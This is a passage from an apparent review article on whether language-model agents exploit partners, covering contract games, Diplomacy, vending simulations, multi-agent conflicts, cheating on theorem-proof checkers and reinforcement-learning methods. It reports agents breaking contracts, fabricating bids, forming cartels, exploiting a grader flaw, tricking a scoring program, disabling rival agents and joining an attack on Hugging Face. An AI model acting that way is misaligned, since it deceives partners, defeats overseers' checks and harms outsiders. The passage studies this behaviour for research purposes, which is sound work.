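| Exploiting customer | 265.0 | 200.0 |
| Complying caterer | 49.8 | 49.0 |
| Exploiting caterer | 145.4 | 56.3 |

A customer who never pays does badly even against a caterer that complies, because the caterer needs the money for ingredients. An exploiting caterer does much better, because it can take the first payment and deliver nothing. This earns it at least as much as honest work, even if the customer then stops paying. Retaliation protects the customer poorly because the customer pays first.

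The researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts to test whether they kept agreements, separately from how well they bargained. The next table shows how the models treated a conditional complier. A defection counts as unilateral if the partner had not defected first.

| Model and role | Games with unilateral defection | Deliberate share | Earnings | Conditional complier's earnings in the same role |
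|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 27.2% | 89.6% | 347.1 | 343.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 44.4% | 96.3% | 355.8 | 343.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 90.0% | 94.9% | 366.1 | 343.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, caterer | 41.7% | 89.3% | 53.9 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, caterer | 16.1% | 27.6% | 40.7 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, caterer | 28.9% | 50.0% | 54.7 | 49.0 |

GPT typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food. This is last-round defection, although the setting does not resemble a prisoner's dilemma. Before any breach by the caterer, GPT complied in 83.1% of payment weeks, almost exactly five payments out of six. A psychopathy-like customer would have refused to pay from the start and ended with $200, so GPT's behavior fits the Machiavellian strategy much better.

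The causes of the caterers' breaches varied more. Claude's breaches were mostly deliberate. In one example, it delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped because forfeiting them was cheaper. About two thirds of Gemini's breaches were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients or cash. If a caterer's defection rate includes many accidents, it overstates how exploitative the model is. The models' ranking also depends on the role, since Claude defected least of the models as a customer and most as a caterer.

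Sajja and colleagues rule out difficulty as the main reason for these breaches. In settings with random prices and losses, they varied a careful caterer's chance of fulfilling the contract from 55% to 95%, but unilateral defection stayed about the same. Clauses that allowed for shortfalls did not reduce it either. However, these results are averaged across models, so they could hide an effect on Gemini as a caterer.

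The models responded when their partner defected first. As customers, they stopped complying in 89.5% to 100% of the games where an exploiting caterer gave them reason to. As caterers, they all eventually stopped complying, but Claude lost an average of $19.60 on ingredients first, while GPT lost nothing. None of the models took everything it could from an unconditional complier, a partner that never retaliates. As caterers, they earned between $44 and $64 against it, compared with the exploiter's $145.

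The prompt accounts for some of this behaviour. It instructed agents to perform the contract and to maximize their own gain in doing so, two goals that are in tension. It also told them that they had negotiated the contract themselves, although they had not. Agents might be more reluctant to break terms they had actually proposed.

The models are less likely to be imitating game-theory texts here than in the standard games, because they still defected when the story changed. The researchers recast one catering environment as hotel cleaning and as AI hosting, keeping the underlying structure but raising the sums of money. Averaged over both roles and all three types of partner, Claude's unilateral defection rate was 32% in catering, 44% in hotel cleaning and 57% in AI hosting. GPT's rose from 58% to 70%, while Gemini's stayed near 25%. The tendency to defect was therefore not specific to one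 story, but for Claude its strength clearly depended on the story.

### Instructions and the prospect of another contract

Adding either of two sentences to the prompt sharply reduced defection, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. One told the agent to avoid violating the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead. The other said that the agent was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner if it violated this one. Advice to plan for several possible outcomes had no significant effect.

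Sajja and colleagues call the second sentence an institutional incentive, but it only described one. No further contracts followed, and nobody imposed a penalty. Still, a calculating customer would have good reason to comply if it believed the sentence. Withholding the last payment gained GPT about $22 over the conditional complier, while a completed contract is worth about $144 more to the customer than no deal. Suppose another contract follows each one with probability δ, and a cheated caterer never deals with that customer again. Compliance then pays when

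144 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 22,

which holds once δ is above about 0.13. Even a modest chance of repeat business should deter this kind of default, as long as the customer can't easily find another caterer.

The model's response to the repeated-game sentence fits a Machiavellian strategy, whereas a psychopathy-like agent would have ignored the sentence. But the model may instead have taken it as a hint that it ought to comply. Researchers could test which explanation is right by stating that the future contracts are worth only $1. An agent weighing gains against losses should then go back to withholding the last payment, while one that had taken the hint should keep paying.

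Compliance reduced the agents' earnings. With either sentence, the customers' earnings fell towards the conditional complier's level, so most of their advantage had come from breaking contracts. Gemini still earned more than the conditional complier as a customer, but only because it continued to defect. The caterers' earnings fell well below the conditional complier's level, perhaps because they became too cautious about shortages. A company that judges its agents by profit alone would therefore have a reason to omit such instructions.

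### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has long served as a test of negotiation and betrayal. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then submit their orders at the same time. No agreement is binding, and players usually need allies to make progress.

Meta's CICERO (2022) combined a language model with a planning algorithm and reached human-level play in Diplomacy after extensive training on human games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) cite a later analysis that attributed its success mainly to better strategy rather than skill in communication. They had general-purpose models play the full game without special training.

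In one of their experiments, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over using an assigned method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. A fake administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and shifted the other powers' attitudes more than twice as far. The researchers told the models to lie, so the experiment measures how well deception works, not how often models choose it. The targets were all copies of Mistral-Small, a small model, and a stronger model might be harder to fool.

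Talking may also have restrained one strong player, OpenAI's o3, which stayed on good terms with other powers even as it grew dominant. It outscored the model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when negotiation was impossible but by only 0.65 when players could talk. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to attack its allies, which would be unusual for a Machiavellian player with so much to gain. The evidence is thin because only the 3.1-point gap was statistically significant and the researchers report no test of whether the two gaps differ.

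In games of Diplomacy, the models reportedly made promises and betrayed one another without being trained to. Some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes, because the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Betrayal is also an accepted part of the game, so even deliberate betrayal is weak evidence of how a model would treat a business partner.

### What a stated plan can prove

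Shi and colleagues collected the private plans that agents made in each round before hearing anyone else's announcement. When an agent planned to announce one dish and order another, its breach was therefore not just a reaction to what the others said.

The plans are weaker evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The researchers asked the agent separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. They then showed it the plan again before the final choice. A model that tends to stay consistent with earlier text would carry out the plan for that reason alone. Hiding the plan at the last stage, or replacing it with a different one, would show how much of the match between plan and action comes from this tendency. The researchers describe the plans as self-reports that may not reflect the model's internal processing.

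An agent can also plan a lie without planning to exploit anyone, as Llama's cheap dinners show. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of single-round games, uses a language model to judge from agents' written reasoning, in 20,428 cases, how aware they were of breaking their word. Reasoning gets the top score if it mentions privacy, applies game theory or notes that others might also deviate. An agent that breaks its promise because it expects others to cheat could therefore get the same score as one that hopes to exploit them.

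The shares of defections labelled deliberate in ContractSim also depend on written reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels in a single pass, using each agent's reasoning and its record of orders, deliveries and payments. Of GPT's 162 defections as a customer, 63 had no usable reasoning to classify.

Behaviour can be evidence of intent even without a stated plan. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) looks for signs of possible deception in Diplomacy by checking whether the moves a player proposes differ from the moves CICERO predicts. In ContractSim, the timing of GPT's defaults suggests calculation, because GPT withheld payment when the caterer had nothing left to withhold. Moving the last payment ahead of the last delivery would test this further, because a customer that defaults only when it is safe should then make that payment.

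## Observation of agents in long simulations and in real use

The games and contracts described so far had a built-in temptation to gain at someone else's expense. In a long simulation or a real job, an agent has to discover such opportunities itself, among many other possible actions. Its behaviour is therefore less likely to be a memorised answer to a textbook problem, but it is also harder to classify, because nobody has defined in advance who the partner is or what counts as cooperation.

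### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries can fail and customers may demand refunds. The model's goal is to end the year with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers.

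One Arena test in 2026 pitted Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The three could email each other under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others had agreed, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

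Sol broke its word to rivals that had just given theirs, but it may not have gained much. Suppose that n sellers share a market equally at an agreed price, that a slightly lower price wins the whole market for one day, and that the price war afterwards leaves nobody a profit. Breaking the agreement then earns the market's full daily profit once, while keeping it earns 1/n of that profit every day. If the agreement would otherwise survive each day with probability δ, keeping it is better when

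δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For three sellers, the threshold is 2/3, which corresponds to an agreement that lasts three days on average. A patient Machiavellian seller with months of trading ahead would therefore have kept to $2.15 longer. Sol may have expected the others to undercut it first, or to ignore a one-cent cut.

Sol's betrayal left customers better off, though only by a cent. Sellers who agree on minimum prices are cooperating at the expense of everyone who buys from them, so the usual ranking of cooperators above defectors doesn't apply here. Andon Labs counts cartels as misconduct, and a model that refused to join one would look better behaved to everyone except its rivals, who would see it as less cooperative.

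Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler market in which such agreements formed without a reported betrayal. Between three and eight agents sold the same product with the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Whether this matching was collusion depends on how far the price stayed above cost, since sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete fully.

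Anthropic attributes this partly to how alike the agents are. Copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choice, so competition between them can disappear. The same tendency had the opposite effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, where the agents settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time, and lost most of what they could have earned together. No agent exploited another in that game, because none was still cooperating.

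### Suppliers, customers and profit

Besides treating rivals badly, Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints from customers who should have received refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It finished with an average of $11,182, a record for the competitive version of the test.

The instruction to make money explains some of this, but models with the same goal behaved quite differently. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all been deceptive and sought power in pursuit of a higher balance. Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, though less than its predecessors, and the testers found no deception or power-seeking. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026)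 described Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models. As in Affonso's games, successive models from the same developer can behave quite differently.

It is unclear whether the misconduct was profitable. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, while Opus 5 behaved badly and set a record. But Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics against an Opus 4.7 that lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman heads the company that makes GPT-5.5, although he was citing Andon Labs' results. These comparisons all mix honesty with general business skill, and skill may well matter more. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year in the non-competitive version, where Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000. Running the same model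 twice, once with an order not to deceive anyone, would show how much the deception earned or lost.

Andon Labs also offers a psychological explanation for Fable 5's conduct. It suggests that models want to misbehave if their training rewarded it but don't want to think of themselves as bad, so they rationalise what they do. The transcripts contain these rationalisations, but whether they influence the conduct is as doubtful as it was for the justifications in Ferraz and colleagues' ultimatum games.

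Each average score comes from only five runs, so a single unusual year can also shift the result. The best-known episodes, such as the one-cent betrayal, were picked out because they were striking. They show that a model can behave this way without being given a textbook game, but not how often it does.

### When people exploit the agent

In Anthropic's Project Vend experiment, customers exploited an agent running a real shop. The agent, a modified version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 named Claudius, lost money partly because Anthropic employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. An agent that gives in whenever a customer asks is close to an unconditional cooperator, which theory predicts others will exploit. However, these customers were colleagues having fun at their company's expense, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how paying strangers would treat such an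 agent.

Newer models may be harder to fool. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, and it could catch the liar only by noticing that its reports contradicted the others'. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Better detection of lies would also protect other agents, because an exploitative agent gains less from testing new partners when few of them are easy to fool.

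### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's study also includes a conflict in which the agents had nothing to gain for themselves beyond finishing their assignments. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

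All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and in some cases disguised malicious code as another agent's. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

The situation resembles Chicken more than a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does best if the other two give way. If none of them does, the software never works for long and all three fail. An agent could therefore win by making it impossible for the others to continue, and this happened in many runs. Claude Mythos Preview considered locking the other two out, called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed it against an endless conflict that would make the software unusable.

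Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent locked out the rest (force), all but one gave up (passivity), all agreed on a solution (truce), or the conflict lasted until time ran out. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached some settlement within two hours.

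The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because it counts as truces some runs in which one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and made peace. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict, and that more skilled models can take forceful action sooner. But an agent that made peace after winning gave up the outcome its instructions asked for, which a purely self-interested agent would not do.

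Truces usually began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. The agents then left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Looking for such criteria was somewhat Machiavellian, but all three agents accepted the result, even though this meant that two of them abandoned their users' instructions.

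The fight started because the agents had incompatible orders and were ready to suspect sabotage, not because they differed in character, since the three agents in each run were copies of one model. All the models received the same orders, so differences between models must come largely from training. The experiment had no comparison group of agents who knew from the start that their colleagues had other orders, which limits what it can show about the suspicion. It also covered a single scenario and only Claude models, tested by their own developer.

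Agents can even ruin a shared resource without noticing that they are in conflict. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each set up a program that checked for a free slot, in some cases 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Someone who saw only the traffic might suspect ruthless competition, but each agent was just trying to get its job done.

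### A hundred agents proving theorems

Some agents take an unfair advantage when they find one, and others object. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, send private messages, report problems to the organisers, and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would reject dishonest proofs.

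After almost an hour, the agents had solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the automatic checker that let it pass off worthless proofs as real ones. The trick spread through the shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Agents | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
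| Objectors | 24 | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed the flaw |

The headline of The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* understates the problem, because only 38 of the 100 agents knew about the flaw. Of those, 14 (37%) used it. The other 24, a clear majority, objected, although nobody had asked them to do anything about cheating by others.

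Agents that used the flaw harmed those that kept the rules. The first accepted proof locked a problem permanently, so an honest agent could work on a problem for a long time and then lose it to a fake proof. The cheating agents were therefore exploiting other agents as well as disobeying the organisers.

The five converts are the most informative group. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) summarises their reasons. Some had seen fake proofs enter the library without any penalty and decided that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. Others had repeatedly lost problems to agents that cheated with a fraction of the effort. The first reason is Machiavellian by the definition used here, since these agents kept the rule only while they expected punishment for breaking it. The second looks more like a conditional cooperator's retaliation, but it also harmed agents that were still honest, because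 each further fake proof took a problem away from them.

The same model ran all the agents, so a fixed trait cannot explain why one cheated and another complained. Each had a different mathematical persona and saw different events in a different order, so small differences in experience may have been enough to change what they did. Some agents did both. Clark reports that two of the converts sent the organisers suggestions for fixing the flaw while they were using it.

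Objecting put agents at a disadvantage. One agent, prover-beta, warned others privately, filed formal reports and then stopped working until the organisers restored fair conditions. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it and announced it on the public board. But prover-beta had started investigating after losing a difficult problem to a fake proof, so it also had a grievance. A third objector guessed that the exercise might be a test of its conduct, a reason to behave well that would not apply in ordinary use.

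The objections did not stop the cheating. Kumari explains that the objectors could not remove a fake proof, reopen a problem, block an agent or impose a penalty, and that nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints during the run. A later section describes experiments that add sanctions of this kind and test whether they work.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so the outbreak was not a fluke. The exact shares are less certain because they come from a case study of a single model, and changing a detail such as the permanent locking of problems could alter them considerably.

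### Giving up one's own task for the group

In another incident, agents cooperated in a way that neither a psychopathy-like nor a Machiavellian strategy seems to allow. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, each of them supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on a message board they had set up themselves. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together to find out how to trick the program that scored them.

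Some of this research required agents to put their own tasks at risk. Several volunteered for experiments that, if they went wrong, would almost certainly make the agents fail, but others needed persuading. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their working budget left and pressed them to take part. One recruiter argued that its target would lose nothing, while the result "saves hundreds". *Liquid intelligence* quotes the reasoning of an agent that received such a message. Its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided to honour its commitment, citing fairness and the high value to others.

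The recruited agent's sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because the agent believed it had already spoiled its chance of a pass by seeing the answer illegitimately. Suppose an agent in this position has a 5% chance of passing, and giving it up raises the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It loses 0.05 expected passes and the others gain 3. An agent would accept this trade if it valued another's success at more than one sixtieth of its own, whereas cooperating in a single round of the standard prisoner's dilemma requires a weight of one half. An agent that cared only about its own score would still have refused.

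Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offers three hypotheses in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). The first is that models learn in training to be agreeable, so they may give in to repeated pressure. The second is that their training text is full of stories about solidarity and self-sacrifice. The third is that developers may have trained them in groups, with rewards for a shared result. The first hypothesis fits the recruited agents well but not the volunteers. The third would be the easiest to check, but only OpenAI could do so.

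This loyalty did not extend to anyone outside the group. While looking for clues about the scoring program, about 700 agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. These agents would have scored very well on a test of how cooperatively they treat each other.

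At least one agent refused to take part, and a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes its judgement that the activity was malicious. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

The 1,200 agents on the board were mostly those that had gone looking for a way to cheat, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so they were not a random sample. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they give no figure for how many agents refused to sacrifice their own task. The incident came under investigation because it went badly wrong, but it was not the only one of its kind. Clark describes an earlier case in which OpenAI agents left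 18,000 posts on a German wiki, where they exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions.

By contrast, 24 of the 38 DeepMind theorem-proving agents that knew about the cheating objected to it. They had explicit instructions against cheating and a channel for complaints, but they also stood to lose from it, because every fake proof took a problem away from honest competitors. On OpenAI's message board, the agents shared the benefits and an outside company bore the harm. Researchers could find out which difference mattered by repeating the theorem experiment with a flaw that harms only an outsider. If the agents then stopped objecting, their earlier objections would have been more about protecting their own interests than upholding the rule.

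## Experiments in which agents are trained for their own payoff

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to exploit its partners without anyone asking it to. Training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely, so if the reward is the agent's own payoff and its partners are easy to exploit, training will favour exploitation. Unlike fine-tuning on questionnaire answers that express dark traits, this method needs no examples of bad conduct.

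A training method meant to prevent this has to produce an agent that cooperates with cooperators but stops cooperating with exploiters. Without the second behavior, the agent is another unconditional cooperator that others can exploit.

### Why two selfish learners end up defecting

Suppose two agents play the standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and neither remembers earlier rounds. If one cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, the first expects

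1 − x + 2y

points per round. An independent learner adjusts x to raise this number and treats y as fixed. Lowering x by 0.1 gains 0.1 points whatever y is, so every update makes the agent less cooperative, and the partner's updates do the same to y. When both go from 0.9 to 0.8, each gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.2 from the other's, so their expected payoffs fall from 1.9 to 1.8. This continues until both always defect and earn 1.

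Agents with memory could escape mutual defection, but usually don't. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p after its partner has cooperated and q after its partner has defected. In a long match, the partner gains by cooperating more often only if p exceeds q by more than one half. An agent that starts with random settings has roughly equal p and q, so its partner learns to defect. Meanwhile, the agent lowers both probabilities because each cooperative move costs it 1 point.

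Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, credit Sandholm and Crites (1996) with first demonstrating this drift, in agents that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found the same with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They subtracted 3 points from each standard payoff. With those points added back, pairs of independent learners averaged 1.02 points per round over 50 training runs, almost exactly what two permanent defectors earn.

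Agents trained for their own payoff can still learn to cooperate. Duque and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Bertrand and colleagues in which Q-learners found the cooperative strategy win-stay, lose-shift. These agents started with optimistic estimates of their rewards and trained against copies of themselves.

### Apples and stories

Cooperation in real life is rarely a single move, so *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) classifies whole policies, the rules by which an agent picks its actions, as cooperative or defecting. A game is a sequential social dilemma if the long-run payoffs of these policies satisfy the same kind of inequalities that define a social dilemma in a payoff table.

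In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the rival leaves all the apples to the other agent. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often if apples were scarce or if the rival was removed for longer. When training changed the firing rate, it almost always increased it. The rate includes retaliation as well as unprovoked attacks, so it measures defection better than exploitation.

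The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, by Pan and colleagues (2023), uses text-based stories in which an agent pursues goals by choosing between ethical and unethical actions. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), reinforcement learners trained without ethical safeguards reached their goals most often and also behaved unethically most often. Language models such as GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between reaching goals and behaving ethically. Part of that trade-off must come from the stories, since an agent can learn to lie for reward only where lying is rewarded. Despite the benchmark's name, a high rate of unethical actions isn't enough to identify a Machiavellian strategy in the sense used here, because a psychopathy-like agent would also act unethically often.

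### Language models trained on their own payoffs

Language models start from human writing rather than random settings, and many cooperate before they are trained for their own payoff, but this training can still make them greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in self-play on three two-player games, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the researchers had hidden the game's name and relabelled the moves A and B, all the models initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but their earnings then fell towards it.

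In the game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their demands. Both do best in the long run by reporting their hands honestly and letting the player with the winning hand take all the coins, which gives each an average of 50 points per round. If both always demand everything, they each average 27.5.

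The trained agents reported their hands honestly and then demanded all the coins, though they had little to gain by it. Under the game's rules, a player who always demands everything from a faithful cooperator averages 52.5 points, only 2.5 more than it would earn by cooperating, while its partner's average falls from 50 to 25. By the threshold formula g/(1 + g), cooperating with a grim partner becomes worthwhile at a continuation probability of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Selfish training therefore destroyed cooperation even where a patient Machiavellian player would have kept cooperating with any partner able to retaliate.

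Piche and colleagues next trained a small Qwen model against a fixed partner, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to earn more at its partner's expense. In some conversations it claimed that scissors beat rock, so that it appeared to hold the better hand, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. No part of the reward referred to deception. A single run against GPT-5 Nano had a similar outcome. Each of these experiments took about 56 hours on one graphics processor, so training a model to exploit a particular partner takes little compute. The two partners might have resisted better with more reasoning, or if they too had been able to learn.

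### Rewards for the partner's payoff or for equality

Rewarding each agent for the sum of both players' payoffs makes cooperation the dominant choice, but it leaves the agent no immediate reason to retaliate. In the standard game, the sum is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating always adds 1. Giving the partner's payoff a smaller weight doesn't make the agent respond to its partner either, because in a single round cooperation is worthwhile only if that weight is above one half, whatever the partner does.

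Retaliation could still raise the summed reward over a longer match by teaching an exploiter to cooperate, but agents that train only with equally generous partners never practise it. In a bargaining game used by Duque and colleagues, agents trained on summed rewards did very well with each other but never learned to retaliate against selfishly trained agents, which exploited them. Piche and colleagues' language models were just as vulnerable. In Trust-and-Split, a selfishly trained agent earned almost three times as much as a partner trained on summed rewards.

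Suppose instead that an agent is rewarded for equality, so that it receives its own payoff minus λ times the difference between the two players' payoffs. Against a cooperator, the agent gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − 3λ for defecting. Against a defector, it gets −3λ for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If λ is above 1/3, the agent does best by matching its partner, so it doesn't exploit cooperators or let defectors exploit it.

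The equality reward has two weaknesses. By the same arithmetic, when λ = 1, cooperation is the better choice only if the partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time. Two independent learners that begin by cooperating half the time would therefore still drift to mutual defection, where their payoffs are equal, though models that start out cooperative might not. The reward can also favour making both players poorer if that narrows the gap between them.

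### Moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained language-model agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards taken from moral philosophy. Their utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. Their deontological reward, named after the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, penalises an agent for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. For comparison, they also used a selfish reward, which is the agent's own payoff.

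The utilitarian model cooperated whatever its partner did, so it can be exploited. The deontological model cooperated with partners that had cooperated and mostly defected against those that had defected, so it comes much closer to passing both halves of the test. Its penalty applies to almost exactly the behavior this article calls exploitation.

However, only half of that behaviour follows from the reward. The deontological agent receives no penalty for either move after a partner has defected, so its retaliation may be a habit that further training could remove. If the reward also included the agent's own payoff, the agent would have a reason to retaliate. In the standard game, a penalty of more than 1 point outweighs the immediate gain from defecting after the partner has cooperated, but defecting is still the better immediate choice after the partner has defected. Such a penalty would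 also deter exploitation in a known last round.

Tennant and colleagues also used moral rewards to make models unlearn a selfish strategy learned in earlier training. This is encouraging for developers who discover exploitation late, but the reverse is presumably possible too. A company that continues to train a moral agent on profit alone may undo the moral training.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a way to train agents without trial and error. The method calculates the best choices for a purely selfish player and for a morally motivated one in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves after the other, then fine-tunes GPT-4o on those choices. The model needs no partner during training, but whether it resists exploiters depends entirely on the choices calculated from the formula for moral preferences.

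### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

The remaining methods keep the agent selfish and change what it takes into account. Foerster and colleagues call theirs LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V₁ the first agent's expected payoff. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

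V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the partner's predicted next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose its own policy partly for what it will teach its partner.

This leads to tit-for-tat because the two response probabilities described earlier affect what the partner learns. Raising p, the chance of answering cooperation with cooperation, or lowering q, the chance of cooperating after a defection, increases the partner's payoff from cooperating relative to defecting, so the partner learns to cooperate more. The agent benefits from that, although raising p also directly lowers the agent's own payoff. If the agent has no memory, p and q are equal, so the partner's incentive to defect never changes and LOLA adds nothing to independent learning.

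In the experiments, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. The table shows the payoff per round for the agent named in each row, on the scale of the standard game.

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| LOLA agent | 1.72 | 1.96 |

An agent gains by switching to LOLA whether its partner is a naive learner or another LOLA agent. When only one agent switches, the naive learner gains too, but it scores only 0.46 points above mutual defection, compared with 0.72 for its LOLA partner. That resembles mild extortion, though two averages aren't enough to establish that the LOLA agent holds the ratio fixed. Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner. A more elaborate version that expects its partner to use LOLA gained nothing from that expectation, but the researchers left open whether an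 adversary could beat LOLA by searching more widely for a strategy.

LOLA agents also misjudge each other, because each assumes that its partner learns independently, which is false when the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to steer the other without allowing for being steered itself. The exact version of LOLA needs access to the partner's internal settings. In a coin-collecting game, LOLA agents with that access picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had to infer the partner's policy from its moves. LOLA is also impractical for large language models because, as Piche and colleagues note, the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters.

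### Advantage alignment

Duque and colleagues derived a much cheaper update. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary policy gradients make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at time t, A₁(t), with

A₁(t) + βγ × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …] × A₂(t).

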